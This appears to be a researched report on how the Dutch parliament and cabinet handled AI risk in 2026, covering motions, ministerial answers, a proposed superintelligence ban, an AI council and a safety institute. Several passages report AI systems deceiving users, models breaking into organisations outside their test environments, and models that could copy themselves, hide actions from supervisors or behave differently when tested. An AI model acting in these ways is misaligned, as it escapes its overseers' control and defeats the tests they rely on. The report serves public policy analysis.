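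The threat of prison could change executives' behaviour in a way that fines do not, because they cannot budget for a prison sentence. But criminal law punishes people for breaking a rule, and two days before the paper came out, Aerdts had told a group of young people that no rule sets a point at which AI development must stop. Dassen also limited personal liability to people who *knowingly* endanger society by ignoring safety agreements, which would exclude a developer who sincerely but wrongly believed a system was safe. Most of the people concerned work in California, where a Dutch prosecutor would need American help to reach them.

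He regretted that drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had removed explicit protection for whistleblowers and a requirement to make a formal go or no-go decision before releasing a model with systemic risks. Both would help against catastrophe, but none of his four demands for the AI Act would restore them. He wanted an independent body to check which systems count as high-risk, looser rules for European start-ups only, a broader liability directive and limits on energy use. In the Act, "high-risk" mostly refers to particular uses, such as hiring or medical equipment, and a model like Mythos comes under separate rules.

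### The answers of 30 June

On the day he presented the paper, Dassen put twelve questions to the minister of economic affairs in a committee debate on innovation. The minister promised written answers by the following Tuesday, and Aerdts sent them on time. *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), by her officials at the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, notes that some of the questions were about themes from Volt's paper. Most of the others were about an American export ban on two Anthropic models and how the Netherlands could catch up economically.

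The table marks the proposals on catastrophe and the other proposals on which the cabinet had given a view. The marks reflect the position as of 30 June.

| Proposal in the paper | Cabinet's position | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent European AI summit | No need, because EU governments already discuss AI regularly | Refused |
| Worldwide coalition, ban and treaty | Dassen did not ask | No answer |
| Verification of AI chips | Dassen did not ask | No answer |
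| Criminal liability | Dassen did not ask | No answer |
| Compulsory insurance | Dassen did not ask | No answer |
| AI council of outside experts | No to a council of *ministers*, which is a different body; a review of how government should keep up its AI expertise was under way | Deferred |
| Only European AI for government | Existing policy already prefers European products, but the cabinet wants to be sparing with preferences in tenders | Partly already policy |
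| Drop the requirement that public investment funds earn their money back | The planned investment bank must make a positive return, though below the market rate if necessary; a decision on the new innovation agency would follow | Refused for the bank, deferred for the agency |
| Join the European plan for large AI computing centres | No room in the budget, as Aerdts had said before the paper appeared | Refused earlier |

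The cabinet did say yes to one question, about whether the country should embrace the economic engines of the near future and act quickly, but none of the paper's proposals depend on that answer.

Aerdts justified refusing the summit by listing forums where governments already discuss AI, such as the EU's Telecom Council and its AI Board. She added that three AI summits would take place during a European "AI innovation month" between 14 October and 17 November. This is a fair answer to Dassen, who had asked for a summit that would turn AI's effects on the economy and society into action and investment. He did not ask about catastrophe, and the proposal barely mentions it. The paper describes the summit as a meeting about where European law can set standards and which sectors need money.

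Another of Aerdts's answers unintentionally gives some support to Dassen's complaint that companies, rather than official institutes with a mandate, were testing Mythos before its release. She wrote that it was impossible to determine the real impact of such models because public technical details were lacking. She also thought it plausible that someone would eventually use one against Dutch interests. Both points give the government a good reason to want its own testers.

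Aerdts also corrected him on the export ban. According to the paper, the two Anthropic models could no longer be used outside the United States, but Anthropic had suspended access for everyone, including Americans. She concluded that European companies had not fallen significantly behind as a result.

Dassen didn't ask about a coalition or a treaty, so the cabinet's silence on them in June is no evidence that it opposed either. In December 2025 the Schoof cabinet had told the House that it was developing an international AI strategy, as it had promised in response to Six Dijkstra's motion. A Dutch government could pursue a coalition of medium-sized countries within such a strategy. The ban had poorer prospects, since the cabinet also rejected a ban on superintelligence.

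### September: a debate and a formal reaction

The paper got its largest audience in the general political debate in September, when party leaders question the prime minister for two days about the coming year. Roderik van Grieken, who founded a Dutch debating institute and is a local councillor for D66, watched both days from the public gallery. He wrote in *Denk ik aan AI, dan denk ik aan Laurens Dassen* that Dassen had devoted almost his entire contribution to AI and pressed four other party leaders and Prime Minister Rob Jetten about it. At one point members laughed at yet another AI question. Van Grieken thought the approach had worked, because people remembered it.

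It also brought Dassen an ally in Henri Bontenbal, whose CDA is in the coalition. On 16 September, Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026) reported that Bontenbal supported looking seriously at new rules for AI, though with some doubts. A governing party's support is useful in a House where the coalition has no majority, but "looking seriously at new rules" could mean a treaty or a labelling requirement for deepfakes.

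On 25 September the cabinet sent the House *Reactie op de initiatiefnota 'Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI'* (2026), its formal response to Volt's paper. Dassen had wanted a European summit that summer, which was already over. The cabinet began by thanking him for raising the subject and agreeing that AI's impact on the economy and society will only grow. It wrote that the Netherlands should use the opportunities while keeping control over that impact. This agreement does not commit the cabinet to any of the 17 proposals.

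There is no sign that the committee had held its own compulsory debate on the paper by early December 2026.

### The liability motion

On 6 November the cabinet published its own vision of AI, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that AI's rapid and disruptive development could profoundly change society, the economy and national security, and that the change was already well under way. This is closer to Dassen's tone than Aerdts's answers in June were. The trade publication IO+ reported in *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) that the cabinet was putting money into infrastructure, safety and help for smaller businesses.

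Three days later, Dassen tabled a motion alone when the House's economic affairs committee discussed the ministry's 2027 budget. In *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (2026), he noted that AI models increasingly make autonomous decisions without permission, with possibly far-reaching consequences. He considered Dutch criminal law inadequate on this point and asked the government to draw up a legal framework that makes clear who can be held liable when AI models cause economic and social damage.

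The first consideration is about loss of control, in almost the sense researchers use. The request is much weaker than the proposal in the paper. Dassen no longer asked for new offences or the prosecution of executives. Although he criticised criminal law, "liable" can equally refer to compensation under civil law. A minister could comply by sending the House a letter explaining the existing rules. The letter could cover the revised EU rules on product liability, which include software and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Dassen had already called those rules inadequate in his paper because they cover injury, physical damage and lost data but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss.

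Clear rules on who must pay would help the victims of ordinary accidents and give companies a reason to be careful. They would do less about catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Dassen's partial answer in June was compulsory insurance, but he left it out of the motion.

The motion's official publication, on 11 November, contains the text but no vote result. Without a recorded majority, the motion represents Dassen's view rather than the House's.

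## Why did the cabinet reject a ban on superintelligence?

On 26 October 2026 a news site reported that the Dutch cabinet saw no merit in a ban on superintelligent AI. The cabinet acknowledged the concerns behind it and did not rule out that rapid technological development could eventually disrupt society. The article almost certainly describes the answers that state secretary Willemijn Aerdts sent that day to Chris Stoffer, the leader of the orthodox Protestant SGP.

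The report gave no reasons for the refusal, but in answers to other members that year, the cabinet made several arguments that also count against a ban. It said that the EU's AI Act was too new to add to, that the danger depended on how people used AI rather than on one model, and that Europe needed advanced AI of its own.

Members asked about autonomous or dangerous AI several times in 2026:

| Members | Subject | Submitted | Answered |
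|---|---|---|---|
| Zwinkels (CDA) | Autonomous AI assistants | 6 February | 29 April |
| El Boujdaini (D66), Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) | Unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model | 24 April | 1 June |
| Zwinkels (CDA) | Assistants that lie and deceive (oral question) | 2 June | – |
| Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (D66) | Shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | After 12 June | 31 August |
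| El Boujdaini (D66), Zwinkels (CDA) | Models that broke into organisations outside their tests | Before 14 September | Postponed on 14 September |
| Stoffer (SGP) | Researchers' warnings of extinction | 10 September | 26 October |
| El Boujdaini (D66) | Anthropic's warning before its stock market listing (oral question) | 27 October | – |

The official publications of the two oral questions contain only the titles. Members get to ask few of the oral questions they submit, so these two may never have been asked. Every set of questions except Stoffer's came at least partly from D66 or the CDA, which are both in the cabinet that had to answer.

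### Assistants that act on their own

Zwinkels wrote her February questions after the newspaper NRC reported on a fast-growing AI assistant that experts considered a "disaster waiting to happen". She asked whether AI should be able to buy things and sign contracts on someone's behalf, and how the country kept meaningful human control in defence, health care and critical infrastructure.

In *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), Aerdts said she shared the experts' concerns. She cited a forecast by the research institute TNO and said that users could lose control over what their AI assistants do, that it could become unclear who is responsible for an assistant's actions, and that an assistant with access to many apps could expose its owner to hackers. She urged great caution with experimental assistants such as OpenClaw and said people should keep them away from confidential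 data.

This is loss of control on a small scale, since the owner can usually still delete a misbehaving assistant. But the question about human control matters at any scale. Aerdts replied that the greater the risk, the stronger human supervision had to be. For high-risk uses, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, the AI Act requires that people can understand the system's abilities, monitor it and stop it.

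Two years earlier, Six Dijkstra had worried that an off switch might not work, and a legal duty to have one does not guarantee that it will. The duty also depends on how the AI is used. An assistant that grades pupils counts as high-risk, while one that runs errands generally doesn't, even if the same model powers both. But Aerdts added that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to interact with other software and hardware could bring the underlying model under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

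She also described a kind of conditional ban in the high-risk rules, under which nobody may use a system for a given purpose if its risks cannot be reduced.

Zwinkels's oral question, *Mondelinge vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels, 2026), was about a report by the broadcaster RTL that AI assistants lie and deceive despite laws and rules. Deception bears more directly on loss of control than shopping does, because a supervisor has to rely on what a system shows, and a system that hides what it is doing could pass the checks Aerdts had described.

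### Mythos and the answer "too early"

In April NRC reported that unauthorised people seemed to have got hold of Mythos. El Boujdaini and Kathmann asked Justice Minister David van Weel and Aerdts what this meant for the country's security. The MPs had wanted the answers for the round table but received them twelve days after it, because some of the information had arrived late.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (Van Weel and Aerdts, 2026), the cabinet stressed that the risks did not come from one advanced model, because freely available models were catching up. It added that much of what an AI product can do comes from its "harness", the software that connects the model to tools and manages its work. As evidence, it cited leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

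The two members had asked whether the cabinet had enough insight into the theft and leaking of models and, if not, what it would do about it. Van Weel and Aerdts did not say whether it had enough. They described what developers must disclose under the AI Act and concluded that governments and the European Commission now had a better view of the risks. However, developers can disclose only the thefts they have noticed.

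When asked whether the existing security standards were good enough, the cabinet wrote that it was not yet possible to say firmly whether the Act's requirements worked. It used this as a reason not to add requirements, writing that more duties to report on security measures, incidents and misuse would come too early because the current ones had taken effect only recently. The rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months by then.

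The cabinet was also wary of giving government bodies access to Mythos so they could find and repair their own weaknesses. It argued that other models could often find the same flaws, and that access would make the country more dependent on a foreign supplier. Those are sensible objections to buying a product, but access would also have let Dutch officials see firsthand what the model could do. The cabinet did not list that benefit among its considerations.

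### The June shutdown

On 12 June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American export decision. Oualhadj and El Boujdaini worried mainly about dependence on the United States. They asked what Europe could use instead, and whether the American government could turn access on and off to pressure allies.

Aerdts (2026) acknowledged that the Netherlands depended on American suppliers for the most advanced AI and that nobody had warned the cabinet about the American restrictions. No European model was as good as Fable or Mythos. She expected little damage to Dutch companies, because the United States had since lifted the restrictions and enough good alternatives had remained available.

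Aerdts's remedy was to develop more AI in Europe. France and Germany were working with the European Commission on a public-private body that would develop advanced, competitive systems, and the Netherlands had expressed provisional interest in taking part. The members also asked about *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe becomes irrelevant if it continues on its present course, and whether Aerdts agreed that the summer of 2026 was the last realistic moment to change direction. She declined to name a deadline because precise predictions about timing were "inherently uncertain", but wrote that the dynamics behind the scenario were real and required action now.

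### Stoffer's question about extinction

El Boujdaini and Zwinkels then asked about AI models that had broken into organisations outside their test environment. Aerdts (2026) postponed the answer on 14 September in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*. She said that the developments were very recent and that the organisations involved had to analyse them further.

By then, Stoffer had raised the risk of human extinction, which neither the general AI motions of April 2023 nor Six Dijkstra's 2024 motion had done. *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie* (Stoffer, 2026) cited two news reports. One was about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibly gambling with people's lives. In the other, an Anthropic employee said there was a chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Stoffer asked Aerdts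 how she judged these warnings.

The subject was prominent in the press that month. According to headlines that Nicolaï cited in his questions, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to brake while they still could, and rival companies agreed that development should slow down under supervision. Nicolaï is a senator, so his questions are not part of the House's record, but some of them went further than those asked in the House. He asked which Dutch and European bodies could stop a dangerous AI system immediately, and under which laws. He also asked whether an emergency procedure in the draft intelligence law would apply if an autonomous system suddenly attacked vital Dutch infrastructure.

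Stoffer waited more than six weeks for answers. On 30 September, Aerdts told him that ministries still had to coordinate (*Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*, Aerdts, 2026). She replied on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice minister (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*, Aerdts, 2026).

Cedar News published *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) that evening. The two-sentence article does not mention Stoffer or any other member. It appears to be linked to his questions, because the official answer came out a few hours earlier and deals with the same subject, and the cabinet's acknowledgement of "those concerns" fits a reply to someone who had listed concerns.

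The next day El Boujdaini submitted her oral question, *Het bericht 'Anthropic waarschuwt richting beursgang'* (El Boujdaini, 2026). It was about Anthropic's warning, shortly before its shares went on sale, that AI could become a safety problem for the world. A company in that position has legal reasons to mention every risk it can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the problem is. But the warning does make it harder to dismiss the concern as something only campaigners believe.

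### Were the existing rules enough?

The cabinet probably refused a ban for the reasons it gave other members against milder measures, although Aerdts may have given Stoffer different ones. The most direct was that the AI Act was too new. If it was too early in June to require more incident reporting, it was certainly too early for a ban. Lawmakers do learn from how rules work in practice, and companies can reasonably expect those rules to stay the same for a while. The Act also has some force, since the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

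Supporters of a ban can reply that these powers come too late. Even in Europe, a company can train a more powerful model without permission or a prior inspection, and it assesses the risks itself. Withdrawing a model from the market would not have helped against the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own test. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar were preparing a bill to ban such AI. The headline of Welingelichte Kringen's *Bernie Sanders wil superslimme AI verbieden* (2026) includes the complaint that AI is currently less regulated than a chip stand. That is unfair to Europe, which has far more rules for AI than for chip stands.

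In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would put the burden of proof on the developer, much like the high-risk rules Aerdts described in answering Zwinkels. If the maker of a grading program has to deal with its risks before a school may use it, it is hard to see why the maker of a superintelligence should have more freedom.

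The best defence of the cabinet's position is that the condition for lifting the ban might be impossible to meet. Engineers usually learn whether something is safe by building and testing small versions, but a small version of a superintelligence might not show how a larger one would behave, or might itself be very powerful. A temporary ban could then last forever. Supporters would accept that if the alternative was a serious chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny would see a permanent loss of new medicines and other benefits for very little added safety. The dispute about the burden of proof therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, and the cabinet had never published a numerical estimate of it.

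### Would a ban hit the right target?

Aerdts told Zwinkels that whether autonomous AI is desirable depends on how and where people use it. From that point of view, banning a level of intelligence is a mistake because it would block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

The comparison holds as long as a person controls the system. People who fear superintelligence think it might pursue aims that its users never chose, in which case its approved use would be a poor guide to what it will do. Aerdts herself had written that a model's autonomy could make it risky, and autonomy is a property of the model, not of its use. Supporters of a ban have the stronger argument here, but it shows only that regulators should look at what a model can do, not that a superintelligence would escape control.

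The cabinet's remark that no single model is to blame is a more practical objection. Suppose a law banned using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. A developer could stay below the limit and add a better harness, or other companies could release smaller models that gradually reached the same capabilities. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more research that is harmless.

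Supporters of a ban can use part of this argument themselves. If freely available models are only slightly behind the best ones, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, then the only time to prevent a dangerous model is before someone trains it. Slowing the leading developers may also slow those behind them, who often learn from the leaders' methods and their models' output.

The evidence on harnesses is also weaker than the cabinet made it sound. The leaked code can show that Anthropic put a lot of work into the software around Claude, but not how well a weak model would do with the same software. In August, Aerdts repeated the point about harnesses, but in the same answer she wrote that Europe had nothing comparable to Fable and Mythos, and she treated the lack of a European model as a serious weakness. If harnesses mattered more than models, European companies could have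 closed most of the gap by writing better software.

The objection still leaves supporters of a ban with a drafting problem, because a company can't check whether a system it hasn't built yet would count as superintelligent. A workable ban needs a criterion that a regulator can measure beforehand, such as computing power, but any such criterion will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Governments have signed many arms control treaties despite the same defect.

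### Could Europe afford one?

The cabinet wanted Europe to have more advanced AI, and a ban would seem to conflict with that goal. In their questions about the June shutdown, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini cited estimates that Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, compared with about 80 per cent in the United States. Aerdts traced the figures to a June 2025 article by the research institute Epoch AI and had no newer ones, but she accepted that Europe was behind.

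Eleven days after rejecting a ban on superintelligence, the cabinet published its vision of AI. It wrote that the Netherlands' choices now would determine how much influence it kept over how AI was developed and used. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the 28-page letter was about using AI's benefits, controlling reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security. Aerdts described success as a nurse having more time for patients.

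Little of that requires superintelligence. Hospitals could use existing models to reduce nurses' paperwork, and a ban on superintelligence, which nobody had built yet, would not take those models away. Someone could therefore support nearly every ambition in Gore-Langton's account and still want a ban. A ban would conflict with those ambitions if European companies had to approach superintelligence to stay competitive, or if a limit on computing power also stopped the large European models the cabinet hoped for.

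Supporters of a ban can also point to the June shutdown, when a government decision took one of the world's most advanced models offline for everyone. Aerdts estimated that the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness was small. But the shutdown worked because the United States government had power over an American company, and because users could switch to rival models, which a ban would have to cover too. Anthropic kept its own copies, so the decision restricted access to the models but did not destroy them.

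The cabinet's best argument is probably that a Dutch ban would stop nobody who is close to building superintelligence, because the most advanced models mostly come from companies outside Europe, under other laws. This argument appears in the answers of 1 June only as a remark about dependence. Rutte had gone further in 2023, when he rejected a pause because he thought people could not stop progress and should not want to, according to Hart van Nederland's *Rutte ziet niks in pauzeren ontwikkeling AI* (2023).

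Supporters of a ban mostly agree that one country cannot do it alone, so many, like Dassen with his treaty, want international rules. The Netherlands could support a ban without being able to enforce it, just as it supports treaties on nuclear weapons it does not own. Its weakness is therefore a reason to oppose only a purely Dutch ban, and Cedar News did not specify whether the cabinet had rejected a national or an international one.

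### What did the cabinet admit?

The cabinet can accept that AI may disrupt society and still reject a ban without contradicting itself, just as people accept that cars kill but do not ban them. It only needs to believe that a ban would fail, have too many drawbacks, or do less good than another measure.

The admission is also weaker than it may seem. To "not rule out" a risk is to say that its probability is above zero, and the intelligence services had said nearly as much in 2024 about AI gaining control over people. Stoffer had asked about the end of humanity, but the reported reply concerns disruption of society, a wider and mostly milder class of harm that includes a power cut lasting weeks.

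Even a small chance of severe disruption normally leads a government to prepare. In June, Aerdts told the V-100 that the unpredictability of AI's effects was a reason to wait and see. In August, she thought it equally impossible to predict when Europe would fall too far behind, but she wanted immediate action. If uncertain timing doesn't justify waiting to address an economic danger, it is also a poor reason to delay preparing for the disruption of society.

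Investing in AI is useful even if the forecast turns out to be wrong, whereas a ban would do a lot of damage if superintelligence proved harmless. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't justify forgoing precautions that would do little damage.

### A ban for primary pupils

Stoffer's questions did not show whether a majority of the House agreed with the cabinet, because members can vote on a motion but not on a written answer. Dassen did not ask for a ban, a pause or a treaty in the liability motion of 9 November.

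Eleven days earlier, during the education budget debate on 29 October, he and the CDA had proposed a ban on generative AI for primary school pupils. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen* (2026) reported that a large majority supported the motion on the day he tabled it. Members of PRO (the merged GroenLinks and PvdA), D66, the Party for the Animals, DENK, 50PLUS, the SP, the ChristenUnie and JA21 also signed it. Together with Volt and the CDA, these parties had won 88 of the 150 seats in 2025, so the signatures alone pointed to a majority. The VVD, the third governing party, did not sign.

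According to the motion, young children develop much of their critical thinking, creativity and imagination at primary school, and using generative AI puts that development at risk. Nieuws.nl wrote that the cabinet should arrange a ban, while Hart van Nederland's *Brede steun in Kamer voor voorstel* (2026) described the aim more softly as countering pupils' use of the technology. Teachers could still use AI to improve their lessons.

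New statutory guidelines require primary pupils to learn how to interact responsibly with an AI system, which is difficult to teach if they may not use one. According to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen* (2026), the motion to ban generative AI for primary pupils did not rule out lessons about AI. Dassen said politicians should not repeat their mistake of embracing social media uncritically. Etkin Armut of the CDA thought generative AI added nothing for children of this age and wanted books to remain the basis.

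The motion shows how a majority of members reasoned, three days after the refusal, about an AI risk unrelated to catastrophe. In the passages the press quoted, they treated the possibility that AI might damage children's thinking as enough to justify the motion, without claiming that it had already done so. Aerdts had said the cabinet would wait for the effects of AI as a whole, and Dassen's comparison with social media is an argument against waiting.

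Members who support a ban on AI in primary schools would not be inconsistent if they also rejected a ban on superintelligence. A school ban is easy to enforce because the government funds and inspects the schools, and it needs no cooperation from the United States or China. It also does little harm, since children can learn to use a chatbot at twelve and the House can reverse the decision if it proves mistaken. Members also knew what they were banning, because many of them will have seen a child use ChatGPT to do homework.

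A ban on superintelligence has none of these advantages, but the possible harm it would prevent is far larger and might be irreversible. Precaution is easiest to justify when acting has few downsides, which is mostly the argument for the school motion, or when the damage would be permanent, which is the argument for banning superintelligence.

The House was not turning against AI in general. On 3 November it adopted a motion by Ilana Rooderkerk of D66 for a national AI strategy in vocational and higher education. Only the PVV and FVD voted against it (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Tweede Kamer wil landelijke AI-strategie voor mbo en hoger onderwijs*). Rooderkerk wanted older students to become skilled in using AI, with an emphasis on critical thinking, checking sources and knowing the technology's limits.

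## Did the House get an AI council or an AI safety institute?

Neither existed in early December 2026. In October 2025, the House voted for an independent AI council against the advice of the state secretary, who then gave the work to an existing government advisory body. The safety institute is under study. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in September 2026 that he wanted one, and an advisory report on it is due in December. The cabinet has not announced a budget for either.

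The institute matters more for catastrophic risk because its staff could test what a model can do, while a council would mostly have to rely on other people's tests.

### Three motions for outside advice

In April 2023 the House rejected a motion for an AI coordination centre. *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023) proposed the centre as a place where policy officials, supervisors and government agencies would meet and learn from each other. The later motions were about getting expert advice. Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled two of them on the same day, and these are easy to confuse because both carry the same two names in a different order.

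| Motion | Request to the government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1041, Rajkowski (VVD) and Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66), 18 October 2023 | Investigate whether a Dutch advisory body would be useful for quick advice on AI developments that affect society and cannot wait for new rules, and whether it should be a new body or part of an existing one | Adopted the same day |
| No. 1075, Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) and Rajkowski (VVD), 18 October 2023 | Set up an independent team of experts by the first quarter of 2024, using existing working groups as much as possible | Apparently adopted, since the cabinet later listed it among the motions it had dealt with |
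| No. 1403, Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) and Six Dijkstra (NSC), 29 September 2025 | Set up an AI council of independent experts to give proactive advice on AI's opportunities and risks | Adopted on 2 October 2025, against advice |

None of the three motions mentions catastrophe or loss of control. A council that advises on "risks" could take up either subject, so the motions are at most indirectly about catastrophic risk.

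*Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) argued that AI was moving too fast for the government to always wait for long studies and legislation. It pointed to the Cyber Security Council, an independent body that advises on digital security, and to other European countries that already had advisers on AI. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023) lists sixteen groups and individual members in favour, including all four governing parties, the PVV and the SP. The motion was easy to support because the cabinet could comply by investigating and concluding that no new body was needed.

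No. 1075, by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, was firmer. It set a deadline for a plan Van Huffelen had described in NRC on 6 September. She had written that she would work on a "rapid response team" of experts from inside and outside government, who would follow the newest technologies and react quickly. No. 1075 also asked for the team to be independent, which is awkward for a team that includes civil servants.

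The cabinet answered no. 1075 with its January 2024 vision on generative AI, not with a team of experts, though the vision did mention setting up an AI advisory council. In the House's written questions about the vision that February, one party group asked what powers the council would have and which themes it would advise on. The group liked the idea of a centre of knowledge but thought that debates about values and ethics belonged in the House. It also found the vision vague about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked what the Netherlands was doing about AGI and whether the cabinet was working on a strategy. The AGI questions came closer to the risks of very advanced AI than anything in the three motions.

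The first quarter of 2024 passed, and the Schoof cabinet took over that July. In September 2025 Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asked for a council without mentioning that one had already been announced.

### Why did the state secretary hand the job to an existing council?

Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) wrote in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* that the government had a "blind spot" for AI and that an independent council could point out new trends, opportunities and risks sooner. They wanted the council to look at how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. Van Marum, the state secretary for digitalisation, advised against the motion, but the House adopted it three days later.

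The cabinet must send the House an explanation after such a vote. Van Marum took almost ten weeks to do so, with an election in between. *Plan van aanpak aangenomen ontraden moties* (Van Marum, 2025) covers eight motions in six pages. The other motions were on subjects such as the American software company Palantir, postal addresses for homeless people and a Frisian version of the government's login system.

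He objected that the government already had plenty of advisers on AI. He named the WRR, the Social and Economic Council (SER), the Cyber Security Council, the government's economic and social research bureaus (CPB and SCP) and the Court of Audit, which checks public spending. He did not want new structures that overlapped with these or got in their way.

This point has some merit, since the SER had written about AI and work, and the SCP about AI and social cohesion. He could also have listed the Advisory Council on International Affairs. Three days later, he and two ministers replied to its report on AI in the Kabinet's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025).

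But each of these bodies looks at AI from the perspective of its own subject, and some work slowly. The WRR took about three years to produce its report on AI. In September 2026 Aerdts postponed her answers about AI models that had broken into outside organisations, because the events were so recent. Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had wanted quick advice for moments like this. The Cyber Security Council could perhaps have provided it, since the models were hacking. If a new model turned out to be good at designing biological viruses, or at hiding its actions from its makers, it is much less clear which body on Van Marum's list the minister should call.

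The Cyber Security Council is also a bit odd on that list. Van Marum cited it as a reason not to set up an AI council, while the members had cited it in 2023 as an example of what one could be. If digital security deserves its own council even though the WRR and the Court of Audit already exist, he needed to explain why AI does not.

A council would not have duplicated the regulators either. The data protection authority and other supervisors check whether organisations obey existing rules, and can punish those that don't. An AI council would have had no power over companies, and would have been useful mainly for telling ministers where new rules were needed.

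To carry out the motion, Van Marum turned to the NDS-Raad, a new council that advises on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (NDS), in which AI is one of several priorities. He thought it could connect AI with related themes such as digital resilience. It differs a good deal from what the House had voted for, and from the council that a group of experts proposed in January 2026:

| | The House's motion | The experts' proposal | NDS-Raad |
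|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent experts | Experts from education, universities and civil society, with no seats for individual companies | Outside experts from business and science, and government members who each lead on a priority |
| Subject | Opportunities and risks of AI | Laws and policy on AI, including investment | The digitalisation strategy |
| Basis | Not specified | An act of parliament | An existing advisory body |

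Government members who lead on AI would be advising on their own work. The council's subject is also a problem. In the same letter, Van Marum was reluctant to change the strategy at all, partly because it is an agreement between four levels of government and the public service agencies. A council that advises on how to carry out such an agreement has little reason to ask whether people could lose control of the next generation of models. Van Marum also planned to consult the council about merging government IT into a single digital service, so it could spend only part of its time on AI.

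The House had asked the government to set up a council of independent experts. Van Marum instead gave the task to an existing council that is only partly independent, so he did not carry out the motion as worded. He was open about what he was doing instead, and members did not get that openness in the letter accompanying the 2024 threat analysis.

In their reply to the international affairs council, the three cabinet members mentioned an AI competence centre and working groups of officials from different ministries as ways to build up knowledge of AI. These could make officials better informed, but they don't give the government an outsider who can contradict it.

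### The appeal of January 2026

On 21 January 2026, more than fifty professors and other AI experts petitioned Rianne Letschert, who was leading the coalition talks, to include an independent AI council in the coalition agreement. Marleen Huysman, who studies digital innovation at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had started the petition with colleagues. According to VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026), the petitioners spoke of a "blind spot", as Kathmann and Six Dijkstra had, and called on the parties to comply with the motions the House had already adopted.

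They described these as motions to establish a council swiftly. That description fits no. 1403, but no. 1041 asked only for an investigation.

The experts wanted the council's mandate to be set in law. This would protect it better than a minister's decision, because a later cabinet would need parliament to abolish it. The council would advise on its own initiative, watch over democratic control and digital sovereignty, and bring together similar councils from other EU countries. It would work with companies but give them no seats, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would exclude the people who know most about the newest advanced AI models from membership, since they work for the companies that build them. The council could still invite them to explain their work without letting them vote on its advice.

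The petitioners named three subjects on which the council could help at once:

- regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under a supervisor's eye;
- Dutch autonomy in technology;
- AI's effects on the courts, health care and education.

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse are not among them. A council with a general mandate could still have chosen to study these risks, but it would probably have spent its first year on other things. Members who wanted the government to prepare for a catastrophe would have had to ask the council for that separately.

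Letschert became education minister in the Jetten cabinet. In June 2026 Dassen was still calling for a council in his initiative paper, and Aerdts pointed him to a review of how the government should keep up its expertise. There is no sign that the cabinet had set up a council by early December.

### What could the Netherlands copy from the British institute?

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of a taskforce the government had started with £100 million. The institute is part of the science ministry, and much of its work is evaluating advanced models. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. They also study abilities relevant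 to loss of control, such as whether a model could copy itself to other computers or deceive the people supervising it.

Companies have let the institute test some models before release. It also publishes free software for running such tests, and funds research on alignment and on keeping AI under control. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It depends on companies' cooperation for early access.

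A Dutch institute could use the British software from its first day. Hiring staff would be harder, because AI companies pay people with the necessary skills far more than a government does. Getting access to unreleased models might be hardest, since an American company has less reason to share them with the Netherlands than with a larger country it already works with. The AI Act provides another route to access, because the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them and can appoint independent experts, perhaps including Dutch ones, to do the work.

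Such tests would fill a gap, because the intelligence services relied on published reports and news articles in 2024, and Aerdts had too few public technical details to judge Mythos in June 2026. A government with its own testers would have better evidence, but it would still have to interpret the results carefully. Testers can more easily show that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

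### From wanting an institute to exploring one

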